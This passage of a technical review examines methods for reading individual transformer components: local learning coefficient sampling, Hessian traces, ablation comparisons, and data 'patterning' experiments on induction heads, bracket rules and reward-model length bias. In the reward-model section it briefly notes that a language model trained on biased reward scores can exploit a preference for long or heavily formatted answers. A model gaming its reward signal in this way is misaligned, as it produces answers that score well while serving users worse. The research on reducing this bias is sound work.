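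1. Start from a random displacement drawn from the localization term alone.
2. Propose a new displacement, made of 0.44 times the current one plus 0.9 times a fresh random one.
3. Compute the divergence on the complete, fixed set of inputs.
4. Accept the proposal if the divergence falls. If it rises, accept with probability exp(−nβ × rise), and otherwise record the old displacement again.

The accept-or-reject rule removes the step-size error of SGLD, so a long enough run samples exactly the component-restricted posterior. Ji and colleagues ran four chains per component, discarded 256 draws from each and kept at least 512. They required an R-hat below 1.01, which means that the variation between chains closely matches the variation within them, and an effective sample size of at least 400 independent draws. All 288 measurements, one per component on each of two input sets, met both requirements.

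Each head here has 2.1 million weights and each MLP block has 33.6 million. With that many weights, a sampler that replaces most of the displacement at every step would normally have almost every proposal rejected. It works here because the loss hardly influences the draws at these settings, and that weak influence matters a great deal for interpreting the readings.

### Readings and replacement effects

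Each of the two input sets contains 128 sequences of 128 tokens. The artificial strings have 5,493 closing brackets to predict, and the natural text has only 177. For comparison, the researchers replaced each component's output with zero or with its average at the same position in other sequences, and measured the same divergence on the same predictions. The table gives the rank correlations between these effects and the readings.

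| Comparison | Artificial strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Zero replacement, all components | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Mean replacement, all components | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Zero replacement, heads only | 0.51 | −0.18 |

On the artificial strings, the correlation also holds among the heads alone and among the 16 MLP blocks alone (0.80), so it is not only due to the large MLP blocks having higher readings and larger effects than the heads. On natural text, it mostly disappears.

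Replacement moves an output in one particular direction, while sampling averages over millions of directions in the weights. Replacement is also a much larger change than a draw, but size does not explain the disagreement. When Ji and colleagues moved each output only part of the way to its replacement, starting at 1%, the correlation stayed near 0.64 on the artificial strings and only rose to 0.19 on natural text.

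Despite their equal correlations, zero and mean replacement also give very different results for one part of the circuit. Setting the outputs of all eight first-layer heads to zero lowers the correct bracket's lead over a wrong one by 1.78 logits on artificial strings, but replacing them with averages lowers it by only 0.14. On natural text, the two figures are 2.28 and 1.69. Most of what these heads contribute on the artificial strings is therefore the same for every string, and only zero replacement removes it.

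It is also hard to tell from a head's reading whether it belongs to the circuit. The curvature measurements imply readings between about 0.37 and 0.81 for the sixteen heads in the circuit, and between about 0.35 and 0.65 for five heads chosen at random from outside it.

Researchers can still use the draws to learn something about what a head does by looking at its output. For one late head in the circuit, Ji and colleagues took eight draws and patched only part of each output change into the trained model. Three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets accounted for 67% of the full divergence on artificial strings, compared with 3% to 4% for random sets of 94 directions. On natural text, the three directions accounted for only 5%. So on the task for which the circuit was found, disturbing this head's weights mainly disturbs the answer.

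### Readings over 154 checkpoints

Ji and colleagues also measured curvature at all 154 released checkpoints. For each component, they compared changes in the trace of its Fisher matrix with changes in its zero-replacement effect from one checkpoint to the next. After they adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, the median rank correlation across components was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

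Most of this agreement comes from a trend across the whole model. Pairing each component's trace with the median replacement effect of all components, instead of its own effect, gives an agreement of 0.50. A component's trace usually matches its own effect better than another component's. The circuit's components agree only slightly better than the rest, with a median of 0.56 against 0.49.

A simpler measurement tracks the replacement effects much better. It is the curvature of the divergence as a component's output is scaled slightly up and down, and its changes correlate at 0.97 with changes in the replacement effect. A strong correlation is expected, because scaling an output down is a small version of replacing it with zero. But controlling for this measurement reduced the trace's correlation with the replacement effect to 0.07.

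To find out why the traces change, they compared neighbouring checkpoints in a selection of 28. They built hybrid models that took a component's own weights, the weights before it and the weights after it from different checkpoints. On average, a component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in its trace. The traces rose late in training almost entirely because of changes in the earlier layers, which supply the component's input. Changes to the typical component's own weights would, alone, have lowered its trace.

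A component's curve over training can rise because the network around it has changed, even if the component itself has learned nothing new. Freezing the other weights isolates the component within one measurement, but they are frozen at different values at each checkpoint.

Ji and colleagues conclude that weight sampling and circuit analysis both describe the map from a component's weights to the model's predictions, and the mathematics supports this. They say the trace follows the model-wide trend in causal effects, while the output-scaling measurement is more informative about an individual component. Their stated limitations are the use of one model, one artificial task and a fixed choice of units, and the choice of units matters most for sampling.

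### When a reading is only a trace

The quadratic formula for the estimate explains both how the sampler could work and what it measured. Write H_C for the component's block of the Hessian and μᵢ for its eigenvalues. If γ is much larger than nβμᵢ in every direction, the denominator is almost γ, which gives the trace approximation used earlier for the small model:

estimate = ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ) ≈ (nβ/2γ) Σᵢ μᵢ = nβ tr(H_C) / (2γ)

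The relative error of this approximation is at most nβ/γ times the largest curvature. In this limit, each draw adds Gaussian noise with variance 1/γ to every weight, and the estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss that the noise causes.

A trace is a sum of diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry belongs to exactly one component. Interactions between components appear only in the off-diagonal entries, so sampling two components together in this limit gives the sum of their separate readings and cannot reveal an interaction. For example, with the loss (u − v)², each weight alone has curvature 2, and the two together have curvatures 4 and 0. The traces add exactly, but the joint LLC is half the sum of the separate ones because the two weights share a single constraint.

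Ji and colleagues repeated all 288 measurements with the same prior width for every raw weight, a standard deviation of 0.001. This sets γ to one million and nβ/γ to 0.001. The readings ranked the components almost exactly as the trace of the Fisher matrix did, with rank correlations of 0.9992 on the artificial strings and 0.9986 on natural text. The typical reading was within 1% of the value the formula predicts. A few dozen random vectors can estimate the same number, but the four chains computed the divergence on the full input set about 3,000 times per component to get it.

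The earlier run in RMS units was close to the same limit, with correlations of 0.997 and 0.999 between its readings and the trace in those units. Yet the two runs ranked the components differently. Their rankings correlated at 0.722 on the artificial strings and 0.556 on natural text.

This happens because the two runs follow different traces. If a raw weight w equals s times its rescaled value, the curvature in the rescaled value is s² times the curvature in w. So the raw run adds up the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ, while the RMS run adds up sᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, which gives more influence to matrices with large weights. The runs also used different overall widths, but close to the trace limit, changing a run's overall width multiplies all its readings by the same number, so their order stays the same.

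The raw readings agree better with zero replacement, at 0.861 on the artificial strings and 0.561 on natural text. The earlier figure of 0.16 was low in large part because of the RMS scaling. The change of text and the small number of natural examples can't fully explain it, because the inputs and the replacement effects are the same here as before.

Despite this advantage, the network's behaviour gives no basis for preferring raw weights. The "raw" weights here also differ slightly from those in the released model, because the software library that loads the model first merges its normalization weights into neighbouring matrices. This leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the curvatures.

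### Ten times the queries and a tenth of the keys

A head's queries and keys affect the model's predictions only through their product, so multiplying all the queries by 10 and dividing all the keys by 10 leaves every prediction the same.

The smallest version has one query weight q, one key weight k and the loss ½(qk − 1)². The curvature is q² when only k is free and k² when only q is free. Rescaling from q = k = 1 to q = 10 and k = 0.1 raises the key's curvature from 1 to 100 and lowers the query's from 1 to 0.01. The estimates below use nβ = 30 and γ = 200.

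| Trained weights | Query alone | Key alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1, k = 1 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.115 |
| q = 10, k = 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The exact LLC is 1/2 in all six cases. The key's estimate rises sevenfold even though the head still computes the same function. This happens because the localization term allows every weight the same absolute displacement, and a displacement of 0.07 is a much larger change to a weight of 0.1 than to a weight of 1.

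In the trace limit, rescaling can make a head's total trace arbitrarily large. If a head's query weights have trace a and its key weights have trace b, multiplying the queries by c and dividing the keys by c gives a total of a/c² + bc². Each head can have its own c, so rescaling alone can put the heads in any order, provided that their curvatures are not zero. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves the corresponding result for rankings by gradient size, which follow the same algebra. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that a linear change of coordinates can set the trace of a Hessian to any chosen value.

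Ordinary training does not seem to produce imbalances as large as a factor of 10. Kim examined eight public models and needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired matrices. But some compression software moves scale from one matrix to another, so a model it has processed could be much less balanced.

Pruning heads by the ranking can seriously damage a model. In the most extreme of 14 tests, Kim took two versions of a text classifier that made identical predictions and removed 22 heads from each according to the heads' gradients. The two selections differed in four heads, and the pruned models had accuracies of 94.84% and 50.92%.

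A possible defence of raw weights is that the model was trained in them. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) finds that standard optimizers respond to this kind of rescaling, so two versions of the same function can learn differently afterwards. Raw units may therefore be right for questions about further training, but they are harder to justify for questions about what a component computes now.

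### What each remedy fixes

Scaling the prior to the weights removes the simplest form of the problem. If all the keys shrink by a factor of 10, their RMS size and the displacement the prior allows shrink by the same factor. Their curvature rises by a factor of 100, so s²H stays the same. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) gives the general rule that tr(G⁻¹H) is unchanged if G, the matrix that defines distances between weights, changes along with the coordinates. Here G corresponds to the localization strengths.

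However, one RMS value per matrix can't correct for every change that preserves the product of two matrices. For example, it can't correct for multiplying one column of the query matrix by 10 and dividing the matching column of the key matrix by 10. Kim also proposes a score for pairs of matrices that stays the same under any invertible change that preserves their product. The score uses gradients, so an equivalent prior for weight sampling would take further work.

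Scaling also requires choosing which checkpoint's RMS sizes to use for measurements over training. Ji and colleagues used those from the final checkpoint, so that a given displacement always meant the same change in the weights. When they instead used each checkpoint's own sizes for seven components, the median rank correlation between the new and original trace curves was only 0.60. Anyone who reports that a component's reading rose at a certain point in training should therefore state which scale they used.

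Repeating the measurement at several values of nβ and γ shows whether the estimate reflects a trace or the LLC. In the trace limit, the estimate is proportional to nβ/γ. If it approximates the LLC, it should level off as that ratio grows. On a panel of 18 components, halving or doubling nβ or the prior width left the ranking almost unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.975. But doubling nβ multiplied the estimates by 1.95 and 1.99 on the two input sets. This is nearly the proportional growth expected in the trace limit, so the stable ranking is not evidence about the LLC.

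Ji and colleagues also used the Fisher matrix's spectrum of curvatures to calculate what the quadratic formula would give at much higher values of nβ/γ. The estimate stops being proportional to this ratio, and by a ratio of 10,000 in RMS units it is typically 28% of the trace formula's prediction for the final model. But it keeps growing well beyond that and never levels off, because the spectrum has no gap between constrained and free directions. For these components, the estimate at any given ratio is a count of directions above a curvature threshold that the researcher chooses. Such a count can still be useful, and unlike the trace it can reveal interactions, but it should be reported with the settings used.

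If several chains disagree, at least one has not run long enough, but chains that agree may all be sampling the wrong neighbourhood, or the right distribution in arbitrary units. Another useful check is to change the sampler while keeping the distribution fixed. When Ji and colleagues lowered the share of fresh noise in each proposal from 0.9 to 0.5, the two new rankings had correlations of 0.998 and 0.996 with the originals.

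Dividing a reading by the number of weights makes components of different sizes easier to compare, and it can reverse their order. In the second layer, the MLP block's trace is 6.6 times that of head 1 in RMS units, but the block has 16 times as many weights, so the head's value per weight is 2.4 times as high. The total describes the whole component's sensitivity and the average describes that of a typical weight, so neither is the correct figure in general. Dividing by the number of weights also doesn't correct for differences in units, because rescaling a head doesn't change how many weights it has.

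### Samplers tested against known answers

A wrong choice of units and a faulty sampler can both distort a measurement, and testing on a model with a known LLC helps to tell the two problems apart. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain and RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD on deep linear networks, which were also used to test three other samplers. One adapts its steps in the style of the Adam optimizer, and the other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, use momentum.

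No sampler was best everywhere. In small networks, the two momentum methods did best across typical and highly degenerate solutions taken together. Plain SGLD gave estimates that were too low only at the degenerate solutions. The RMSProp and Adam variants gave estimates that were consistently too high at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. In larger networks, where they could compute the exact answer only for the most degenerate solutions, the RMSProp and Adam variants did best.

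They also counted how often each sampler ranked two networks correctly. In the larger networks, the RMSProp and Adam variants did this well over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, including steps too small to give accurate values. This is some of the best evidence for trusting the order of readings more than their values.

However, the benchmark used very different settings from the transformer experiments. Its ratio nβ/γ is about 72,000 with a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, whereas Wang and colleagues used 0.15. A direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.499 to the estimate at the benchmark's ratio and 0.0007 at theirs. The benchmark therefore tests samplers where the estimate should be close to the LLC, and a sampler that passes could still return little more than a multiple of the Hessian trace at the settings used for attention heads.

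The benchmark also barely tests badly scaled weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland varied their networks with random invertible changes that preserve the LLC, but these changes stretched or shrank any direction by a factor of at most 1.65, to keep the weights numerically well behaved. Rescaling one pair of matrices by a factor of 10 and repeating the test would show how much each sampler's estimate depends on the scale of the weights. Deep linear networks don't cover every kind of flatness either. Their LLC is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of exact solutions, but this rule fails even for a loss as simple as x⁴.

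Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tried an indirect check on real language models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They estimated the LLC of whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and compared it with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, checkpoints with higher estimates needed finer rounding, and a straight line explained about 98% of the variation. They still list two main limitations, the estimates' sensitivity to the sampler's settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values.

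This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real about the models, but weaker evidence that they measure the LLC in particular. Rounding makes a small and fairly random change to every weight, and the trace of the Hessian also predicts the damage from such changes. A sharper test would compute the trace for the same checkpoints and see whether it or the LLC estimate better predicts how much rounding each model tolerates. Rounding one head at a time would extend the test to single components.

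## Using component readings to choose training data

The readings discussed so far describe the neighbourhood of one trained network. If a component's readings capture how it depends on data, they should help predict what happens when a network trains on different data with all its weights free. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning*. They measured how each attention head responds to different text, worked out which change to the training data should shift the heads in a chosen way, and retrained the model.

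It was not certain that this would work. Influence functions, an older method, estimate how giving a training example more weight would change a trained model. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies of language models found that these estimates can correspond only weakly to the real effects of reweighting or filtering data.

### Inverting the response matrix

Let μᵢ be the expected excess loss when only component i varies, and let hₖ be a small extra share of data type k in the training mixture. The susceptibility χᵢₖ gives the first-order change in μᵢ per unit of hₖ, apart from a factor nβ that is the same for every entry and can be left out. With the susceptibilities collected in a matrix,

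dμ = χ dh

This predicts the change in the components from a change in the data. Wang and Murfet run it backwards. They choose a target dμ and solve for the data:

dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when χ has one. Because there are usually far more data types than components, many data changes would reach the target. The pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. If no data change reaches the target, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

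Suppose that two heads respond to extra code and extra prose as follows.

| | Extra code | Extra prose |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Head B | 0.9 | 1.0 |

To raise A's value by 0.01 and leave B's unchanged, the formula gives

dh = (1/0.19) × ( 1.0 × 0.01, −0.9 × 0.01 ) = ( 0.0526, −0.0474 )

So the mixture needs about 5.3 percentage points more code and 4.7 points less prose. Raising both heads' readings by 0.01 takes only 0.5 points more of each, because the heads respond so similarly that moving their readings together takes a much smaller change in the mixture than moving them apart.

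The similarity also magnifies errors. If B's true response to code is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the first data change raises B by 0.05 × 0.0526 = 0.0026, about a quarter of the change intended for A. Real heads also have this problem because one shared pattern dominates the small model's response matrix. *Patterning in Practice* also notes that even if the estimates of χ converge to the true matrix, their pseudo-inverses need not converge to the true pseudo-inverse. Adding a small constant before inverting would make them converge, though to a slightly different answer, and the paper did not test this.

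A singular value decomposition splits χ into modes, each of which pairs a pattern across components, u, with a pattern across data, v, at strength σ. If the target is one of the u patterns, the formula gives v/σ, so the researcher only has to reweight the data along the matching v.

### Speeding up and blocking induction

Wang and Murfet used this shortcut on the two-layer language model. The second principal component of its response matrix separates induction patterns from other tokens, so they used each token's value on that principal component as v. They took readings from all sixteen heads. For the estimator, which combines averages from the component-restricted and full posteriors, they refer to Baker and colleagues.

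Each token's value then determined the weight of its loss in retraining. Tokens with values below −2, which tend to be repeats of rare sequences, had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens with values above 0 always had a weight of 1, and the weight changed linearly between −2 and 0. Wang and Murfet trained four models with different seeds at each setting, sixteen in all. They had readings for only about 4,000 steps' worth of text, so the models trained on the same text several times, for up to about 20,000 steps.

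The prefix-matching score used to measure the result is the attention that a head gives to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. It is a fair test because it does not depend on susceptibilities. With weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier and had higher scores. Models with weight 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with weight 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern.

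As a side effect, setting the weight to 0 changed the readings for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Wang and Murfet show the loss for only one seed per setting. In those runs, the model with weight 1 predicted the original data best and the model with weight 0 predicted it worst, so encouraging induction made predictions slightly worse overall.

The experiment supports the choice of tokens better than it supports the equation. The equation predicts how each head's expected excess loss will shift, but Wang and Murfet report attention scores and susceptibilities instead. The target is also odd: taken literally, it pushes the previous-token heads and the induction heads in opposite directions, although they belong to the same circuit. The conflict arises because their matrix combines both layers, whose loadings on the second component have opposite signs.

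Wang and Murfet also mention that the raw susceptibilities to induction patterns are positive in every head. Under the sign convention of Baker and colleagues, this would mean that even the induction heads suppress induction. The mismatch term from the full posterior has more probably raised all the values. The selected tokens may still be correct, because the second component depends mostly on differences between heads.

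The only control was the unweighted model, so the experiment can't show whether the readings were needed. Setting the weight of repeated sequences to zero removes most of the benefit of copying them, so it should block induction no matter how the researcher found the tokens.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, suppressed copying with a simple rule and no component readings. They trained a model with about a billion weights and ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the same context, which covered 31.7% of tokens. Under ordinary training, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, but only one did under this rule. They also ran a control that the patterning experiment lacked, in which they ignored the loss on the same number of tokens chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, models copied random sequences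 with 93.7% accuracy under ordinary training, 93.5% with random masking and 13.3% with the rule.

Nobody has compared the rule with the readings in the same model, so the readings might still pick better tokens, particularly for speeding up induction. The tokens would have to be much better to justify the extra computation. Wang and Murfet estimate that the readings for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. They suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, which would take less computation.

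### Choosing between two bracket rules

The second experiment uses small transformers that decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is properly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A model can therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting. The omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because only a model that checks the nesting classifies them correctly.

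Wang and Murfet sampled all the weights together, so every reading comes from the full posterior, not individual components. The response matrix has one row for each of the two solutions, nesting and counting, and the target is to lower one solution's LLC and raise the other's. By the free-energy formula, the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC when both fit the data equally well. Wang and Murfet assume that ordinary training favours it too.

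Write χ_N and χ_C for the nesting and counting rows, a and c for their squared lengths, and b for their inner product. For the target (−ε, +ε), which favours nesting, the pseudo-inverse gives

dh = ε/(ac − b²) × [ (a + b) χ_C − (b + c) χ_N ]

If the rows have the same length, this is a multiple of χ_C − χ_N. Wang and Murfet also assume that the rows are orthogonal, but equal lengths are enough. We can then favour nesting by adding examples that raise the LLC of counting much more than that of nesting, or favour counting by adding examples that do the reverse.

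To find such examples, the researchers averaged the readings of the three models closest to each rule on 1,024 training examples. The examples with the largest gaps between the averages in one direction were "almost nested", meaning a correct sequence followed by two extra closing parentheses. In the other direction, they chose "almost equal" examples, in which the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two and closing parentheses are ahead for much of the sequence. They generated more examples of each kind, replaced other incorrect sequences with them, and trained 100 models on each dataset, using 10 seeds and 10 orderings of the data.

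| Training data | Predicted effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, barely changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Rises for counting | Falls for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes moved training in the intended direction, and with the "almost nested" data all 100 models learned to count. However, one of the two LLC predictions was wrong. The "almost equal" data were predicted to make counting more complex, but they favoured nesting by making nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a linear approximation, which is plausible, since the added examples made up more than a third of the new dataset.

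The original data were again the only control. Both kinds of example are near misses, which a person might have thought of adding without any sampling. An alternative that would take little compute is to choose the examples on which nesting and counting models differ most in their loss. If those examples shifted training equally well, the LLC would not be needed to explain the result.

Wang and Murfet also tried to change the fin of spacing tokens on the map of the small language model. They replaced runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces, and the fin lost its shape. In another model, they turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, and a new fin of brackets appeared. They designed these edits by looking at the map, without inverting any readings, and used the mixed-posterior susceptibilities only to draw the new maps. The edits show that changing the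 training data can change the maps, but they don't settle whether the model is counting.

### Length bias in reward models

*Patterning in Practice* applies the method to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and they tend to overrate long or heavily formatted answers. A language model trained on their scores can exploit this.

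The target comes from RM-Bench, a set of test pairs with three levels of difficulty. In the Easy pairs the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one, in the Normal pairs the styles match, and in the Hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A biased model does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

The paper started from a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with about 9 billion weights. No component was singled out. The sampler varied all the weights, so the readings come from the full posterior near the trained model, and the quantities to be shifted are its expected losses on the three groups of pairs. Each of 74,508 training pairs j received the weight

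ρⱼ = 1 + α ( χ† dμ )ⱼ

with dμ = (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, and α = 250. This target asks for a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower loss on the others. The researchers chose these values after trying several. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the better and worse answers and used the positive weight.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points after retraining. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark of general quality. The results are averages over five seeds, except for the length rule, which had a single run.

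| Model and method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, three target losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fifteen target losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, length rule | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, weights from 9B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, weights from 9B | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weights from 9B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

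With three target losses, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while overall accuracy on RM-Bench hardly changed. The gain was 36 points for chat and almost nothing for code. The same weights worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models. They had little effect on Meta's Llama 3.1, where the gain was 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6. The researchers took no readings on Llama, so this result tests only whether the weights transfer and leaves the method itself untested there.

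The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where Easy accuracy fell by 44 points. The researchers traced this to 2,112 training pairs in which the better answer was at least twice as long as a refusal. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13 points, while the gain on Hard pairs stayed at 14.6. This is good evidence that the weights of particular pairs have the effects the researchers attribute to them. The target with fifteen losses, one for each difficulty in each of five subject areas, avoided most of this fall in accuracy but reduced performance on RewardBench 2 more.

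The length rule reweighted pairs only by the difference in length between their answers. It overcorrected so much that the model did better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. The researchers matched the rule's strength to the spread of the patterning weights rather than tuning it, so a gentler version might have done much better. They also compared their results with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model and needs no retraining. Its best published gain on Hard pairs is 13.2 points, on a different model. The patterning readings took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors.

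The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither is a held-out test. The changes were also large. At the chosen strength, the linear formula predicts shifts about as large as the losses, and the researchers claim only that the formula gives a useful direction.

A gradient-based score is the most important missing comparison. Let g be the gradient of a target loss at the trained weights and gⱼ the gradient of the loss on pair j. If the local posterior is Gaussian and both losses are roughly linear across it, then

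χⱼ = −gᵀ ( nβH + γI )⁻¹ gⱼ

Apart from a factor of nβ, this is the standard influence function with damping. When γ is much larger than nβ times the curvatures, it is approximately proportional to the dot product of the two gradients, which a researcher can compute without sampling. The experiment used nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, so this applies to any direction with a curvature well below 167. The dot products might therefore have selected much the same pairs. They would not work for a head's excess loss, because its gradient is close to zero at the trained weights.

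### Whether the choice of head matters

Of these experiments, only the induction experiment used component readings to choose data. It suggests that the readings contain usable information about which tokens matter for induction, but not that this information is specific to a particular head. Induction heads change position with the seed, so readings from heads 1:6 and 1:7 of the original model cannot show what the heads in those positions will do in a new model.

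A component's reading can predict how new data will affect the model without predicting how they will affect the component. For example, suppose a model outputs a + b, both weights start at zero, and new data change the correct output from 0 to 1. With b frozen, a has to move by 1. If both weights train and b learns ten times as fast, b moves by 10/11 and a by only 1/11. The reading for a correctly predicts the change in the output, but most of that change comes from b.

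*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports a similar result in real models. It computed influence functions using only one head's weights, in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Deleting the most influential samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Deleting or duplicating random samples had no such effect. This is better evidence than the patterning experiment that readings from a single head can select useful data.

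The same results suggest that the chosen data do not affect only one head. In the smallest model, different induction heads shared many of their most influential samples, while other heads shared far fewer. When the model was retrained, data chosen for one induction head also changed the others. Chen and colleagues then generated artificial text from patterns in the samples selected using the 14-million-weight model. This text raised the induction scores of the 160-million-weight model by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on samples selected using the larger model itself. The readings seem to identify data that favour induction in general. Chen and colleagues also point out that a sample may affect a head indirectly, through an earlier component such as a previous-token head.

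Several controls would separate these explanations.

| Control | What it would test | Run in the patterning papers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight random data equally strongly | Whether any change of this size has the effect | No |
| Choose data with a simple rule | Whether the readings add anything | Only the length rule, once and untuned |
| Choose data with an unrelated head's readings | Whether the choice of head matters | No |
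| Choose data with all-weights readings | Whether restricting the sampler helps | Not for induction |
| Freeze the named heads during retraining | Whether the circuit needs those heads | No |

The last control requires the same seed and data order as an ordinary run, so the researcher knows where the induction heads would normally form. If the reweighted data still speed up induction when those heads are frozen at their starting weights, the circuit has formed elsewhere, and the readings predicted a property of the data and the architecture.

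Some of these comparisons may not need retraining. A researcher could rank the same tokens by the covariance from the restricted draws alone, by the mixed estimator, and by readings with all weights free. If the three lists were nearly identical, retraining on them could not show an advantage from sampling one component at a time.
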